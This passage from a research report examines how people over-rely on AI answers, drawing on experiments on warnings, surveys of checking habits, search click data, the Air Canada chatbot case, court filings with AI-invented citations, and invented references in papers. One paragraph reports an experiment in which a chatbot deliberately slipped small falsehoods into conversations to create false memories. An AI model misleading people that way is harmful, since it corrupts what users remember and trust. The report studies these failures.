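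Blanchard and colleagues report that all three measures reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. People became warier of the model's advice in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In some groups, people felt more confident after making a poor choice about whether to trust the model.

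Whether general wariness is worth having depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them wrongly, and people accept everything. A warning then makes them reject 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. They avoid 20 errors but lose 45 good answers. The warning does more good than harm only if:

**harm from accepting a wrong answer ÷ benefit from accepting a right one > right answers rejected ÷ wrong answers rejected**

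Here the right-hand side is 45/20, or 2.25. That may well hold for drug doses but not for trivia.

If half of the answers are wrong, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the same warning would prevent 100 errors and lose only 25 good answers. The right-hand side then falls to 0.25, and the warning looks excellent. Experimenters like to plant many errors because it gives them more data, but this makes any remedy that lowers people's trust in all answers look better than it would with an assistant that is usually right.

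Yazan and colleagues found that the two effects can go closely together. They asked participants to rate how hard each question was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, a rating one standard deviation above average went with about 2.5 times the odds of a correct answer, compared with an average rating. When it was right, the same difference went with about a fifth of the odds. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Still, those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were clearly not just noticing its mistakes, because they also did worse when it was right.

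Another remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own first. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance, but Liu and colleagues warn that they take effort and can discourage people from taking good advice.

### How far the experiments carry over

Nearly all these researchers chose the errors themselves because they had to know which answers were wrong. This makes the results unsuitable as estimates of how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use. Marcoccia and colleagues picked film details that participants could hardly know, and Jones and colleagues had a model argue for falsehoods. We would expect both choices to make people accept more wrong answers than usual. However, many participants knew that they were in a study about AI or had read that the advice might be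 wrong, which we would expect to make them accept fewer.

Low stakes probably also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Participants lost at most 10 cents for a wrong answer about a film, and even that made them somewhat more careful. Someone deciding whether to take a drug has far more reason to check. Medical students and members of the public still did poorly in the health studies, but the patients in those studies were fictional.

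Most of these experiments test how people respond to wrong answers supplied by the researchers, so the age of the models matters less here than it does for error rates. It matters more for people's expectations, because someone who has used a good assistant for a year may have learned to stop checking, and a single laboratory session can't reproduce that. Current models may also make errors that are harder to spot than the ones researchers planted.

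Most experiments also stop when the participant gives an answer, though a false detail can stay in memory after that. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes an experiment in which a chatbot added small falsehoods to a conversation. People later had more false memories and remembered less of the correct information, and someone who remembers the false version has no reason to check it.

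None of these experiments compares unsupported inferences, gap filling and outdated answers. Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the 18 studies they examined compared how much people checked different kinds of content, such as medical advice and something less risky. Kaate and colleagues' experiment with personas comes closest to testing gap filling. Liu and colleagues used altered details from an article in one task and false travel information in another, but the tasks differed in so many other ways that comparing their scores would mean little.

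Outdated answers have had the least attention. Three of Yazan and colleagues' six questions concerned facts that can change, and the answer to one of them did. During the experiment, the country with the most forest per person was Suriname. By the end of November, the source behind that answer had been updated, and the correct answer was Guyana. The researchers had finished collecting data by then, so they did not observe how people would treat "Suriname" once it was wrong.

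A direct comparison would not be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the museum notice and a reply containing one error, varying only the error. They could ask how far each person trusted the claim, and record whether they opened the notice and what they decided to do. The results might well differ by error. A visitor who opened the notice to check "parking costs £5" would find nothing about parking. One checking "entry is free" would find the word "free", and one checking "it closes at 17:00" would find that exact time and might overlook "in winter".

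## Evidence from everyday use, surveys and court records

Researchers rarely know which answers were wrong in everyday use, because nobody planted the errors. They rely on people's accounts of their habits, records of what people click, and the few wrong answers that appear in public documents. Most of the resulting figures are easy to misread without knowing which total they are a share of.

### What people say about checking

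The widely repeated figure that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking it comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). Their researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

The original finding behind the 66% figure is narrower. The researchers asked employees who use AI at work how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% figure includes everyone who didn't answer "never", so it counts an accountant who skipped one check in two years the same as one who never checks anything.

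In the same survey, the researchers also asked employees about five careful habits, such as verifying output before using it and considering the tool's limitations. On average, about half said they did these things most of the time or always, and only 4–7% said they never did, depending on the habit. This doesn't conflict with the survey's less favourable results, because someone can check most answers and still leave some unchecked. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report both careful habits (53% against 40%) and careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%).

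*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports the 66% as the share of employees who "trust LLM outputs without checking them". This wording leaves out "ever" or "at least once", which makes an occasional lapse sound like a habit.

They also cite the consulting firm EY's AI Sentiment Index 2025, in which fewer than one in three users said they checked AI-generated content. In Germany, the figure was 27%. Both figures are well below the half of employees who told the Melbourne researchers they were usually careful. The difference may come from the wording, or from employees describing their work, where a mistake can embarrass them.

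People's accounts of how often they check answers are unreliable. They have to sum up hundreds of conversations from memory, and they may count rereading an answer as checking it. They also know that checking is responsible, and KPMG warns that employees may have under-reported careless use for that reason, although the survey was anonymous. Even an accurate reply would not separate how often people check right answers from how often they check wrong ones.

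People also can't report errors they never noticed. Ryser and colleagues questioned 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two-thirds said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Of those who had noticed errors, 58% said they recognised them by their poor content. A wrong but plausible detail, such as a parking fee, would be harder to spot this way.

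In the Melbourne survey's one question about consequences, 56% of employees who use AI said they had made mistakes in their work because of it, including 25% who said this happened rarely. This question measures harm more directly than one about checking, but it covers only mistakes that people discovered and may include cases where the employee misunderstood correct output. The result is also a share of employees rather than answers, so someone with one mistake in a thousand answers counts the same as someone with one in ten.

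### What people click

Browsing records do not depend on people remembering what they did online. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses March 2025 records from 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these, or 18%, produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
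|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The percentages are shares of visits to search pages. Pages with and without summaries answer different kinds of search, which could also affect how often people click. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks what year a film came out may need only the year. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which gives the same click rates, says that observational data like these can't show that the summaries caused people to click less.

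The 1% is also approximate. Pew's researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different summary or none. They collected only the first three sources cited in each summary. They also recorded only the user's next step, so a person who searched again and then opened a reliable page would not count as having clicked a source.

Still, hardly anyone checks a summary by going straight to its sources, and correcting for these limits would probably not raise the 1% figure to a large one.

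People open sources more often in chatbots, at least in a research setting. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the rates were highest for ChatGPT, where participants hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from systems whose references were less accurate.

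An unopened link doesn't prove that the reader acted on the answer. Suppose a hundred people see a summary saying that a museum closes at 17:00, and one clicks the source. Click records don't show how many of the other 99 planned their afternoon around that time, and how many were only curious, noticed a different time in the ordinary search results below, or rang the museum.

### A customer who acted on a wrong answer

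The record in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* includes both a chatbot's answer and what the customer did with it. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought tickets at the normal price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

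In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave him the wrong policy. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the airline had argued the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with that policy, but the link did not prevent the harm.

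The case is better evidence about readers than about language models. The conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. Nobody established whether the wrong answer was out of date, a misreading of the policy or an invention.

The case became public only because Moffatt found out that the answer was wrong, had lost enough money to care, had kept a screenshot and was willing to bring a claim. Someone who finds a museum closed after a model gave the wrong opening hours has usually lost only an afternoon and kept no evidence, so that error is unlikely to become public.

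### Counting court filings

The largest public record of people acting on wrong answers comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that it leaves out mere allegations of invented material, but includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and not confirmed. It has grown quickly:

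| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | *Commit or Abstain?* |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the October figure from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

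*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an interview with Charlotin, gives the latest count and suggests that the problem has begun to shrink. Charlotin's database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He credits better models and tools for the decline.

That may be right, but the fall is uncertain because cases take time to reach the database. The four quarterly counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held 712 of those in late December, so Charlotin found about a quarter of them later. If the third quarter of 2026 is equally incomplete, its count will rise to about 500, which is more than the first quarter has now. The first quarter's count may rise too, though probably by less.

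There is also evidence that newer models do not always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same legal drafting tasks and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from 2024. They tested no models released after late 2025, so their results offer little evidence about why filings might have fallen this year.

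### Who files them

People representing themselves account for most of the cases. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the database had 1,345 cases in April 2026. Of these, 803 (60%) involved people without a lawyer, 509 (38%) involved lawyers and 16 involved judges. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 cases involved lawyers by November.

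A separate British list has a lower share of lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of the 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't a count of proven AI errors.

Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often. For that, we would need to know how many filings each group prepared with AI. People without lawyers account for more cases than lawyers do (803 against 509), but they would be the more careful group if they had prepared ten times as many such filings.

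Professional training doesn't prevent the error. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to the extract in guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. People can therefore make this mistake by relying on a summary at the top of a search page, even if they never ask a chatbot to write a brief.

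### Why invented citations dominate the record

Charlotin describes the material in his database as "typically fake citations". Gap filling is the easiest error to prove, because anyone can look up a citation's case name, volume and page and find that the case doesn't exist. Its frequency in the database therefore doesn't show that it is the most common error in legal work.

Some errors take more work to find than others, and Hicks lists how to detect each kind. A free online tool can find a nonexistent case, but only a careful reading will reveal that a real case doesn't support the argument. To find out that a later court overturned a case, a reader needs a citator, a service that tracks what happened to each decision. Most citators require a paid subscription. In this report's terms, the nonexistent case is gap filling, the case that doesn't support the argument is an unsupported inference,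 and the overturned case is an outdated answer.

Opposing lawyers and judges also have reasons to check citations in court filings. The lawyers' side gains if a citation is false, and the judge has to rely on it. The result is often a written decision that researchers can find. Nobody has a similar incentive to check a travel plan or a summary of a medical leaflet.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six cases invented by ChatGPT. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's entry for the case also lists seven misrepresentations of case law, which are less well known than the fake cases.

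Lawyers who correct a filing may remove only the obvious error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute about legal fees. The defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims that the cited cases didn't support. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which turned the false quotations into unsupported inferences that are harder to spot.

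Software can't yet check legal briefs reliably. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in extracts from real briefs and asked models with search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. That share would probably be lower for real briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test extracts did.

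Public examples of people acting on unsupported inferences or outdated answers are much scarcer. Willison recorded one case in which an unsupported summary reached print, as a remark that the New York Times wrongly attributed to Pierre Poilievre. The error came to light because Poilievre is a public figure whose statements are on record. Outdated answers are the least likely to be documented. An old tax threshold or benefit rule was once correct, so a person who discovers the mistake may blame their own memory or an old web page.

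### Invented references in research papers

Unlike the court records, scientific papers provide a total from which to calculate a rate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases of academic work, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found.

A missing title isn't always an invented one, since authors misspell titles and cite obscure works. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many references failed to match before language models became popular, and counted only the increase since then. By August 2025 the increase was:

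| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, as an estimated share of all references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published journal articles | 0.27% |

They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, so a few careless authors can't account for most of them. This suggests that many authors accept a model's suggestions without looking up every one.

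Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85% of the invented references remained in them. Reviewers and editors could have looked up the titles as easily as a lawyer can look up a case, but they had less reason to. The estimate leaves out any papers that journals rejected.

Even with this total, we can't tell how often authors accept an invented reference, because the 0.39% for arXiv is a share of all references, including those that people found themselves. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which between 20% and 91% of the references that models supplied were invented. If the true figure is 20% and models supply one in ten of all references, then 2% of references would be invented before anyone checked, and authors would be catching about four-fifths of them. If models supply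 only one in fifty, 0.4% would be invented before checking, and authors would be catching almost none.

### What can be estimated

The court database has a similar gap at every step. Its total is what remains after several kinds of loss:

**recorded cases = filings with invented material × share that somebody detects × share that a court writes about × share that reaches the database**

The 2,334 recorded cases imply about 4,700 filings if half of such filings reach the database, and about 233,000 if one in a hundred does. The database therefore gives a rough minimum, which shows that the problem is real and widespread, but it can't give a rate.

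Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He is clearly right when compared with the millions of cases that courts handle each year, but most of those involve no AI research. A lawyer deciding whether to trust an AI assistant needs to know how often filings prepared with one contain an invented case, and nobody has counted those filings.

Combining figures from different sources doesn't show how often AI summaries mislead readers. For example, Oumi found wrong answers in 9% of the Google AI Overviews it tested, and Pew found that people opened none of the cited sources on 99% of visits. These figures can't be multiplied to conclude that about 9% of summaries mislead their readers, because Oumi's questions were much harder than ordinary searches and people who don't open a source haven't necessarily believed the answer.

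The available records indicate that readers seldom open the sources that a search summary cites, and that some people, including professionals with a duty to check, put invented material into documents that affect others. Researchers have measured the rate of invented references in research papers, at least in four large collections. No public record gives even a rough minimum for how many people act on unsupported inferences or outdated answers.

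An organisation with its own chatbot could better measure how often people act on the chatbot's errors, because it has both the conversations and the customers' later requests. Air Canada, for instance, could have searched its chat records for every customer who received the same wrong answer about bereavement fares, then calculated what share of them bought a ticket and later applied for the reduction. That share would have included customers who acted on the error but never complained.
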